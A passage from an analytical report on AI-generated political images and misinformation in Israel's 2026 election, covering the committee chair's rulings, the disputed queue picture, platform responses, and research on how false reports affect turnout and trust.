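Sohlberg also ruled against Eisenkot, after Likud complained about a campaign video that placed him among AI-generated soldiers in Lebanon, at a military ceremony and at the door of a bereaved family. Sohlberg (2026), in case *תב"כ 87/26*, held that army uniforms are a public asset that no party may use for campaigning, and that generating soldiers with AI is no different from hiring actors in uniform. Eisenkot's side had argued that AI gave him no unfair advantage because Likud could use it too. Sohlberg answered that the law also protects the army's non-political image.

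| Dispute | Posted | Petition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yashar and a civic group against Smotrich | 23 June | 26 June | Removal order on 26 July |
| Likud against Eisenkot | 10 July | 21 July | Removal order on 6 August |
| Yashar against Yonatan Urich | 29 July | None | Urich deleted the video the same day |

Sohlberg took 30 days to decide Yashar's petition and 16 to decide Likud's. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Video Sparks Election Misinformation Dispute in Israel* gives the date of Yashar's petition. Likud had asked for a temporary order, but Sohlberg refused because the party had waited 11 days to petition and the case raised several legal questions. His reasons suggest that a prompt petition in a simple case would have had a better chance of getting one.

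The third dispute ended within hours, without a ruling. Urich, an adviser to Netanyahu, had posted an AI-generated video of Netanyahu and Donald Trump making fun of Eisenkot. The Jerusalem Post reported that he deleted the video after Yashar's lawyers sent him a warning letter. It had 2,926 views when Meiri recorded the count that day for his own letter. Meiri also complained about five older posts by Urich, including realistic pictures of Likud billboards in Tehran and Khan Younis, but it is unclear whether he removed those.

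A lawyer's letter works quickly only if the recipient complies. It probably helped that the labelling rules were three days old, that the video showed an American president saying things he had not said, and that Yashar had just won a case. These circumstances might not have persuaded a prime minister in the last hours of an election he was losing.

Sohlberg also had many cases. His decision in Likud's case against Eisenkot is number 87 for the 2026 election, while a decision he cites from two days before the 2022 election is number 32. If the numbers follow the order of filing, parties brought far more cases in 2026, and earlier.

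### Did the queue picture need a label?

If FakeReporter was right that an image generator made the Sakhnin picture, the picture meets most of the definition in section 2A2, because it showed a place and an event and people could take it for a photograph. It had no known label. The remaining question is whether the posts that carried it were election propaganda.

Chairs of the committee have generally asked whether a publication's dominant effect is to win votes, and Netanyahu's post probably meets that test. He was a candidate, voting was under way, and his campaign was urging right-wing voters that afternoon to respond to Arab turnout. EconoTimes reported that he used the picture with an appeal to vote Likud.

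Channel 14's original report is harder to classify as propaganda. A report that a queue has formed is news, even on a channel that supports the prime minister. If every news item that helped one party counted as propaganda, the committee would be supervising journalism. The channel is responsible for publishing a fake picture as news whether or not the labelling law applies.

Netanyahu could have argued that he had only shared a broadcaster's report. But Section 2A2, as Meiri quotes it, has no exception for sharing and does not require that the publisher knew the material was fake. The word "publishes" could cover anyone who presents a picture to a new audience, and adding an appeal for votes turns a news item into campaign material. However, a very broad reading would also cover someone who forwards the picture to a family WhatsApp group. No known ruling settles how broadly the word applies.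 A sensible chair might order a candidate to delete a shared fake without punishing them for believing it.

His defence would be weaker if he wrote the Rahat caption himself, because he would then have done more than pass on Channel 14's report about Sakhnin.

If the picture of veiled women was a separate, older photograph, section 2A2 would not apply, because a camera took the picture and putting a false caption beside it is not digital editing. A petitioner would have needed section 13, which is a poor fit. Smotrich's video and Likud's doctored picture invented links between rival politicians, but a picture of anonymous voters attributes nothing to a rival. The Joint List could have argued that the picture interfered with its campaign by discouraging its supporters, though it would have needed to explain how.

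### Could an order have come before 10pm?

Middle East Monitor published the Joint List's accusation with a little over five hours of voting left. In that time, a petitioner would have had to notify Netanyahu, gather evidence and file a petition, and Sohlberg would have had to hear the other side and issue a temporary order.

This was possible but unlikely, mainly because evidence was hard to get quickly. Under section 2A2 a petitioner has to show that the picture is a digital creation, and FakeReporter did not publish its finding until the next day. A statement from staff at the polling station in the picture might have been quicker to get than an expert's analysis, if anyone could tell which station the picture was meant to show.

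Someone other than the Joint List could have petitioned. A civic group joined Yashar's case against Smotrich, and Meiri threatened to petition in his own name. FakeReporter or a rival party could presumably have tried too. There is no known petition over the picture, nor any known warning letter of the kind that worked on Urich.

Even a successful petition would have had a limited effect. Sohlberg's orders in the earlier cases applied to accounts the losing side controlled. Almog Cohen and Yinon Magal would not have had to delete their posts unless the order named them, and nobody could have recalled screenshots from private chats. An order at 8pm might still have attracted enough news coverage to warn some people who had already seen the picture.

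### The voter-tracking dispute

The committee responded much faster to complaints about its own polling stations. Soon after the polls opened at 7am, Bennett's party Together (B'Yachad in Hebrew) complained that Likud representatives around the country were using an app to record who had voted. By 10.14am the committee had rejected the claim and Together had filed a second complaint, according to The Jerusalem Post.

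A party representative inside the polling station hears each voter's name and could mark it in an app. Campaign workers could then skip supporters who have already voted and spend the evening telephoning the rest. In an opinion of 4 September, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute called information about who has voted the parties' "golden egg" and warned that they could use it to discourage voting as well as encourage it.

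On election morning the committee restated the ban on passing this information to parties. Likud said it had done nothing wrong. It had set up booths outside polling stations, where voters could choose to give their details. That is different from a representative using information that voters must give in order to vote.

An app in use near a polling station does not show that anybody broke the rule, because the names could have come from the booth outside. To prove its case, Together needed a witness who had seen a representative enter names inside the station, or data that included people who had never stopped at a booth.

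In its second, somewhat more specific complaint, Together said its representatives had reported the use of an app called Elector at polling stations in a moshav, a cooperative village, in the Lower Galilee. The party did not name the moshav, so outsiders could not check the report. It is unclear what the committee concluded.

In its reply to the first complaint, the committee acknowledged only the incident in Moshav Yarhiv and called the nationwide claim false. It replied within about three hours of the polls opening, too soon to know what representatives were doing at every station. "No evidence so far" would have been more accurate, and the committee said roughly that about the claims of spoiled slips two hours later.

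The first complaint should therefore count as unsupported and the second as unresolved. Likud's later tracking allegation against Ra'am and the Joint List needs the same kind of evidence, though Likud listed the stations and said it had affidavits.

### What did the platforms do?

No platform is known to have removed, labelled or restricted any of the items in FakeReporter's study. This includes X, Telegram, and Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The companies may have acted without announcing it.

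The only known correction on a platform is the Community Note that Mendel saw under Netanyahu's picture of women with covered faces. X normally shows a note only if raters who have disagreed about other notes agree on it, so that one political camp cannot get a note shown on its own. This requirement can delay notes when most raters support one side or the other.

Notes also do not always address whether a picture is real. In April Netanyahu posted an AI-generated video in which Bennett and Lapid peeled off masks to reveal Arab politicians. The note quoted in The New Arab's *Israel PM Netanyahu posts AI video of political rivals transforming into Palestinians* (2026) did not mention AI, but said that Netanyahu had been the first to offer Mansour Abbas a place in government. Few people would have thought the masks were real, so the note addressed the political argument instead, and some users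 found it as racist as the video.

TikTok published the clearest rules before the vote. It banned paid political advertising, required labels on realistic AI-generated content and promised to remove fabrications that could mislead voters, according to The Jerusalem Post. It is unclear whether the queue picture circulated on TikTok or how well the company enforced its rules.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, had recently criticised Meta over a similar problem, an AI-generated video from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The board called for better detection tools, separate rules for AI-generated content and a timely response when such content is misleading. On 27 October, a timely response would have had to come within a few hours, and the picture's main audience was on X, where the board has no authority.

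### When did the corrections arrive?

The corrections that came before 10pm mostly concerned the voting process. Checks of the pictures and rumours came later.

| Claim | Response | Known time | Polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Yisrael Beytenu slips at station 45 in Kiryat Ono | Committee said the station had them | By 10.14am | Open |
| Likud tracking voters across the country | Committee called it false | By 10.14am | Open |
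| Organised spoiling of slips | Committee had no indications of it | 12.24pm | Open |
| Queue picture | Joint List called it a fake | By 4.47pm | Open |
| Netanyahu's 6.06pm post of veiled women | Community Note | After 6.06pm; exact time unknown | Unclear |
| Queue picture and cash truck | FakeReporter's study | 28 October, by 6.40pm | Closed |
| Netanyahu's pictures of Arab voters | BBC investigation | By about 29 October | Closed |

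Staff could answer the Kiryat Ono complaint by looking in one tray. The claims about tracking and spoiled slips covered the whole country and were much harder to check.

The committee is not known to have commented on the queue picture, although it had staff in Sakhnin. It could have asked them how long the queues were and whether any station looked like the one in the picture. Their answers would not have proved that AI was involved, but they could have helped the committee give voters a neutral answer that afternoon. The committee had good reason to be cautious, since it may appear to take sides if it comments on candidates' pictures during voting. A plain statement about waiting times would carry less of that risk.

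Fact-checkers had a harder job and fewer people. Einhorn (2026) reported that the fact-checking desk at the newspaper Globes had found 35 deepfake items a day on three consecutive days in mid-October. A desk with that many items has to decide which to check first. Netanyahu's post deserved priority because of its audience and because a correction would be much less useful after 10pm.

Nobody can properly compare the reach of the claims and the corrections. Kahan gave a view count for the queue post, but no figures are known for the committee's statements, the Joint List's accusation or FakeReporter's posts. The earliest known reports of the accusation were in English and Turkish (in Haberler). Hebrew media may also have covered it that afternoon, but if they did not, few of the Likud voters Netanyahu was addressing would have come across it.

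If the publisher deletes the post, a correction can also fail to reach people who have already seen it. Anyone who saw the picture at 3pm and never returned to it would not know that anything had changed. A Community Note has the advantage of staying attached to the post, but it helps only people who see the post after the note appears. If a post gets three-quarters of its views before then, the note can accompany at most the remaining quarter.

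In principle, a correction published from the same account under a court-like order could reach more of the original audience. Sohlberg refused to order one in Bennett's case, out of concern that it would revive the story. That concern was reasonable a week after publication, but it would be less convincing on election day, when the story is already spreading and people can still act on the false report.

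### Should the committee have stronger powers?

Five days after the labelling rules took effect, The Jerusalem Post called them only a beginning in its editorial *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI*. The newspaper called for a fast complaints process, meaningful penalties, and holding parties responsible for coordinated posts from supposedly independent accounts. It also urged social media companies to act quickly on clear evidence that a realistic video falsely portrays a candidate. Otherwise, it argued, campaigns may decide that the advantage is worth breaking the rules.

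The campaign gave this argument some support. Smotrich's video stayed up for a month after Yashar petitioned, and costs of 10,000 shekels are small for a party in the government. A party that released a fake on the last afternoon would have even less to fear, because any ruling would probably come after the vote. But stronger penalties would not reach everybody, and the editorial acknowledged that labelling rules for Israeli parties cannot stop foreign governments or anonymous networks.

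A fast order can also do serious harm if it is wrong. Long queues did form in Arab towns on 27 October. If the picture had been genuine and the Joint List mistaken, an order based on a few hours of argument would have suppressed a real photograph of citizens voting and put a prime minister at a disadvantage. A later apology could not have restored those hours of campaigning. The harm from leaving up a fake until the polls close is equally irreversible. The chair would have to choose between these risks with little time and incomplete evidence.

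Sohlberg recognised part of this problem in the case against Eisenkot. He wrote that the law should limit campaign methods without unduly restricting the content of political debate, and noted that Eisenkot could make the same argument without AI-generated soldiers. This reasoning also applies to the queue picture, since an order against it would not have stopped Netanyahu from warning about Arab turnout in words, as he did repeatedly.

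Katzman (2026), in *The link between Netanyahu family photos, AI and Israel's approaching election*, supported some limits on AI in campaigns but warned against letting the government or any politician control "what citizens may see". He wanted identical rules for coalition and opposition. Sohlberg's record is reassuring here, since he ordered Likud, Smotrich and Eisenkot to remove material, but a future chair would have the same powers and might be less even-handed.

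Satire also needs protection. In February Avigdor Liberman posted an AI-generated Valentine's Day picture of Netanyahu holding hands with Mansour Abbas. It was plainly a joke, but it also suggested a political alliance, much as Smotrich's video did about Eisenkot. Meiri argued that the labelling law has no exception for satire. The committee's test, whether viewers might think the material is authentic, is more lenient towards jokes but leaves much to the chair's judgement.

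The committee also risks spending its time on trivial cases. According to an August column on the news site Walla, *המסר מותר, הפיקסל אסור* (2026) (roughly, "The message is allowed, the pixel is forbidden"), the committee had to spend precious hours deciding whether a cannon in the background of a video was a forbidden use of army assets, when it was supposed to be dealing with forgeries, bots and false information. More powers would bring more petitions, and parties would have a reason to use them against each other.

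A narrower power might avoid some of these problems. On election day, the chair could require a candidate who posts a picture of a polling station to say within an hour who took it, where and when, or else add a notice that the source is unknown. Giving these details would be much easier with a genuine photograph than with a fake. The picture could stay up, and the chair would not have to decide in an afternoon whether it was AI-generated. The requirement would have covered the old photograph of veiled women as well as the Sakhnin queue, because it includes the date.

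The labelling duty expires in October 2027, so the Knesset will have to return to the subject. Unless it passes a new law, the next dispute over a fake picture will depend on the wording of a 1959 law.

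## Did the false reports change votes or trust in the result?

Nobody has shown that the false reports changed who voted or which party they chose. The reports may have prompted some Likud supporters to vote, but the polls and turnout figures have other plausible explanations. Arab turnout rose so steeply that the reports cannot have kept very large numbers of Arab citizens at home. Many Israelis already doubted the election before 27 October, and it is hard to separate the reports' effect on trust from the effects of losing the election or of Likud's later claim that it was stolen.

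### Did the warnings bring out right-wing voters?

Likud did better than expected. Jaffa reported that Yashar was leading the polls on election morning, but it finished six seats behind Likud. Elman's (2026) ynet article, *יש ארבעה שחקנים שיצטרכו לעשות חושבים* (roughly, "Four players will have to rethink"), quotes Shmuel Rosner, who polls for Channel 13's news, as saying of Likud's rise that "we didn't see it at any stage". A late rush of Likud voters would explain the surprise.

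Ordinary polling error would also explain why Likud did better than earlier polls suggested. The exit polls gave Netanyahu's bloc between 50 and 60 seats. Late mobilisation cannot easily explain that ten-seat gap, because the polls all covered the same day's voters. If surveys of people who had just voted could differ that much, earlier polls may have underestimated Likud for weeks.

Turnout figures don't show whether the false reports changed votes either. Most of the increase in turnout since 2022 came after 10am, and outside the Arab towns turnout rose by roughly five points over the whole day. This is consistent with an afternoon surge on the right, but also with one among Netanyahu's opponents. Some voters had decided to vote long before the posts appeared, including the about 70,000 Israelis who, according to Jaffa, flew home to vote.

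A researcher could compare hourly turnout in Likud and Yashar strongholds before and after Netanyahu posted the picture. A jump only in the Likud areas would suggest that the picture had an effect, but the warnings he was also posting without the picture, or Likud's loudspeaker cars, could also have caused it. To isolate the picture's effect, the researcher would need two similar groups of voters, only one of which had seen it.

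*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook randomly assigned American users to groups that saw different messages on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Most users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked "I voted". Others saw the reminder without the pictures, or no message. The researchers checked public voting records and found that the version with friends raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message, while the plain reminder had no detectable effect.

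The experiment is old and used a neutral message, so an alarming post from a prime minister could have a larger or smaller effect. But the experiment measured actual voting, and it gives some idea of how small the effect of an election-day post can be.

### How many viewers would it take to move a seat?

An average seat took about 45,000 votes. Dividing the 5,690,778 valid votes that Israel National News reported by 120 gives 47,423, which is slightly too high because the total includes votes for lists that won no seats.

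If each person accounted for two views and 30% of viewers were abroad, there would again be 700,000 viewers in Israel. For simplicity, this estimate assumes that all of them could vote and that 80% had already voted or firmly made up their minds, which leaves 140,000 people whose behaviour could still change. For Netanyahu's bloc to gain the votes behind one average seat, 45,000 of them would have had to vote for it instead of staying at home. That is 32% of the undecided viewers, or 6.4% of all viewers in Israel.

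Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Views per person | Viewers abroad | Already committed | Viewers in Israel | Still undecided | Share of undecided needed | Share of all Israeli viewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 70% | 1,200,000 | 360,000 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 700,000 | 140,000 | 32% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% | 300,000 | 30,000 | 150% (impossible) | 15% |

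These rows show how many people would have had to change their behaviour, not how many did, which nobody knows.

The last seat allocated can depend on far fewer votes, such as the 6,679 in Likud's appeal. If a party were 7,000 votes short of its next seat, the false reports would have to sway 5% of undecided viewers under the assumptions in the middle row, or 1% of all viewers in Israel. That is much easier to imagine, but it is still larger than the effect of 0.39 percentage points in the Facebook experiment, which would come to about 2,700 votes among 700,000 people.

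The picture might conceivably have affected one seat, but it seems very unlikely to have come close to deciding who had a majority. Netanyahu's bloc needed eight more seats for a majority, or about 360,000 votes at the average number of votes per seat. That is more than half of the 700,000 viewers and well over twice the number assumed to be undecided.

### Did the reports discourage Arab voters?

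The false reports did not prevent the steep rise in Arab and Druze turnout that the Israel Democracy Institute recorded, but turnout might have been higher without them. If the reports had kept 1% of eligible voters in the north and the Triangle at home, or about 8,400 people, the loss would be too small to notice in so large an increase.

The reports could also have motivated some Arab citizens to vote. Some said they voted because of racism from the government, and a prime minister's warning about their queues may have given others the same reason. If the picture frightened some people out of voting and angered others into voting, the turnout figure shows only the net effect.

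It is also unclear how many Arab voters saw the picture. Netanyahu was addressing Likud supporters in Hebrew, although news of the Joint List's accusation may have spread the picture further. Researchers could ask Arab citizens whether they saw it and, with permission, check the official lists to see who voted. This would not prove that the picture affected turnout, because people who follow political news closely are more likely both to see such a picture and to vote.

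### How much trust was there before the vote?

In the Israel Democracy Institute's 2025 Democracy Index, 65.5% of respondents expected the next Knesset election to be free and fair. The Jewish People Policy Institute's *January 2026 Israeli Society Index* found that a third of respondents were not sure the election would be fair, and nearly 40% were uncertain whether the public and the parties would accept the results.

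Many Israelis were worried about the integrity of the election by the summer. The Israel Democracy Institute surveyed 751 adults between 28 July and 2 August for *Overwhelming Majority of Israelis Think There is Danger* (2026). It found that 72% of Jewish and 58.5% of Arab respondents thought there was "a danger to the integrity of the elections". Among Jews, the figure was 90.5% on the left, 76% in the centre and 66% on the right. The question began with President Herzog's warning of such threats, which probably encouraged people to agree.

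A month later the institute surveyed 755 people for *Israelis Reveal Their Main Considerations in Deciding Which Party to Vote for* (2026). Of these, 59% thought Israeli political groups were likely to try to influence the results improperly, and 51% expected foreign interference. Only 22% thought improper domestic interference "very likely", according to the full figures in the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Israeli Voice Index* (2026). In the same survey, 56% thought it likely that some people on the losing side would reject the results and respond with force.

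About 71% of people in a survey commissioned by the Israeli Internet Association said they had encountered false information about the election frequently or occasionally. The figures were similar on the right (73.3%), in the centre (69.5%) and on the left (68.9%). The survey covered 1,005 people (*Quarter of Israelis consider using AI for election votes, survey shows*, The Jerusalem Post, 31 August).

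These answers record what people believed to be false. A Likud voter might have counted a true report about Netanyahu as false, and someone who believed a fake report would not have counted it. The survey therefore shows that suspicion was common in every camp, but not that each camp saw the same amount of false material.

The last known measurement of trust before the vote was a Gallup poll, which found that 56% of Israelis had confidence in the integrity of their elections, down from 71% in 2023 and an eight-year low (Chalfant, 2026, *Israelis lose faith in elections ahead of vote*, Semafor, 20 October). The posts of 27 October cannot explain this decline because Gallup had already measured it.

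### Did trust fall after the result?

When the committee announced the results on 4 November, Sohlberg called attempts to cast doubt on them "a real danger", according to Xinhua. The most direct evidence of how many people shared those doubts is a study by Nimrod Nir of the Agam Institute, in which 67.3% of respondents rejected the claim that the election was "stolen". Maariv's *מחקר חדש קובע* (2026) (roughly, "New study finds") reported the study in late November.

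The other third may include people who were unsure about the claim as well as people who believed it. But the two answers to another of the study's questions add up to exactly 100%, so respondents may not have had a "don't know" option. In that case, close to a third may have chosen an answer that accepted the claim, perhaps without much conviction.

Comparing Nir's figure with Gallup's cannot show whether trust rose or fell, because someone may doubt that Israeli elections are honest in general without thinking that anyone stole this one. Repeating Gallup's question with the same wording and method would give a much better comparison.

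Other surveys after the vote measured satisfaction, which differs from trust because a voter can accept the count as accurate and still dislike a parliament in which neither bloc has a majority. Israel National News' *JPPI Poll* (2026) reported on 8 November that 62% were dissatisfied with the election results. The Jerusalem Post's *Most Israelis unhappy with election results but hopeful about democratic future* reported that the Israel Democracy Institute found 61% dissatisfied in a survey of 753 people between 29 November and 3 December. Only 27% of Jewish respondents in that survey were satisfied, which implies that about four in five Arab respondents were.

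In the same survey, 51% of respondents were optimistic about the future of democratic rule, up from 45.5% in September, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Plurality of Israelis Prefer an Eisenkot-Headed Government With Support of Arab Parties*. Among Jews on the left, the share rose from 24% to 58%, while on the right it fell to 52%.

This pattern makes it harder to blame false reports for distrust on the right, because in many countries people whose side loses an election trust the system less afterwards, whether or not anyone alleges fraud. The left's recovery also suggests that Yashar's unproven claim of systematic sabotage did no lasting damage to trust among Netanyahu's opponents, though a better election result may have hidden some damage. A survey of the same people before and after the vote could compare voters of the same party who did and did not see the fraud claims.

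### What have experiments found?

Experiments can separate the effect of a fraud claim from the effect of losing an election, because researchers choose at random who sees the claim. The best-known experiment, *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski et al., 2021), showed American participants tweets that alleged fraud in the 2018 congressional elections. The tweets slightly lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Donald Trump, but did not lower support for democracy. Adding fact-checks from mainstream sources did not measurably restore confidence.

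Corrections can work better on specific facts. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. On a five-point scale, fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points, while the false items had raised those beliefs by less than 0.07. FakeReporter's correction might convince many people that the Sakhnin picture was AI-generated but still leave them suspicious of Arab turnout.

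The right messenger may help people trust the result. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey et al., 2025) tested two approaches in the United States and Brazil. Some participants read about how officials protect elections before they saw fraud claims. Others read statements vouching for the election from people whose political interests should have made them sympathetic to such claims. Both approaches raised confidence and reduced belief in fraud. The nearest Israeli equivalent to those statements was Zini's announcement about bribery. Netanyahu had chosen Zini to lead the Shin Bet, but the announcement came three weeks after the vote, when many people had probably made up their minds.

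Research on AI-generated political material gives little reason to think the picture was unusually persuasive. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed about 5,700 Americans an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. Somewhat under half of those who saw the video believed it, and the other versions were about as convincing. A picture of a queue is less dramatic than a video of a scandal, so the same claim in words might have been nearly as convincing.

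### Does it matter if most viewers already agreed?

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak et al., 2024) argues that false material mostly reaches a small group of people who are strongly motivated to look for it. Many of Netanyahu's followers must already have worried about Arab political power, and the picture could hardly have converted them to Likud.

This is a strong argument that not many people switched parties. It is weaker for turnout, because Netanyahu's appeal was best suited to people who agreed with him but had not voted by 5pm. It is weaker still for trust, because the fraud claims in Berlinski's experiment lowered trust mostly among people who supported the politicians making them.

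Fraud claims can also discourage the voters they are meant to rouse. *Online engagement with 2020 election misinformation and turnout in the 2021 Georgia runoff election* (Green et al., 2022) matched about 40,000 Twitter users to voting records. Users who had liked or shared claims of a stolen election were slightly less likely to vote in the runoff than expected. The study was observational, so something else about those users may explain the difference. A Likud supporter who believed that somebody was spoiling the party's slips could have either hurried to the polls or decided that voting was pointless.

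Small effects may also build up. In *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that seeing a false headline once made people somewhat more likely to believe it later. By the evening of 27 October, Israelis had heard for months that somebody might steal the election, and that day both Netanyahu and Eisenkot's party had said somebody was trying to. Another post may have changed very few minds, but it repeated an accusation that will be familiar to voters at the next election.
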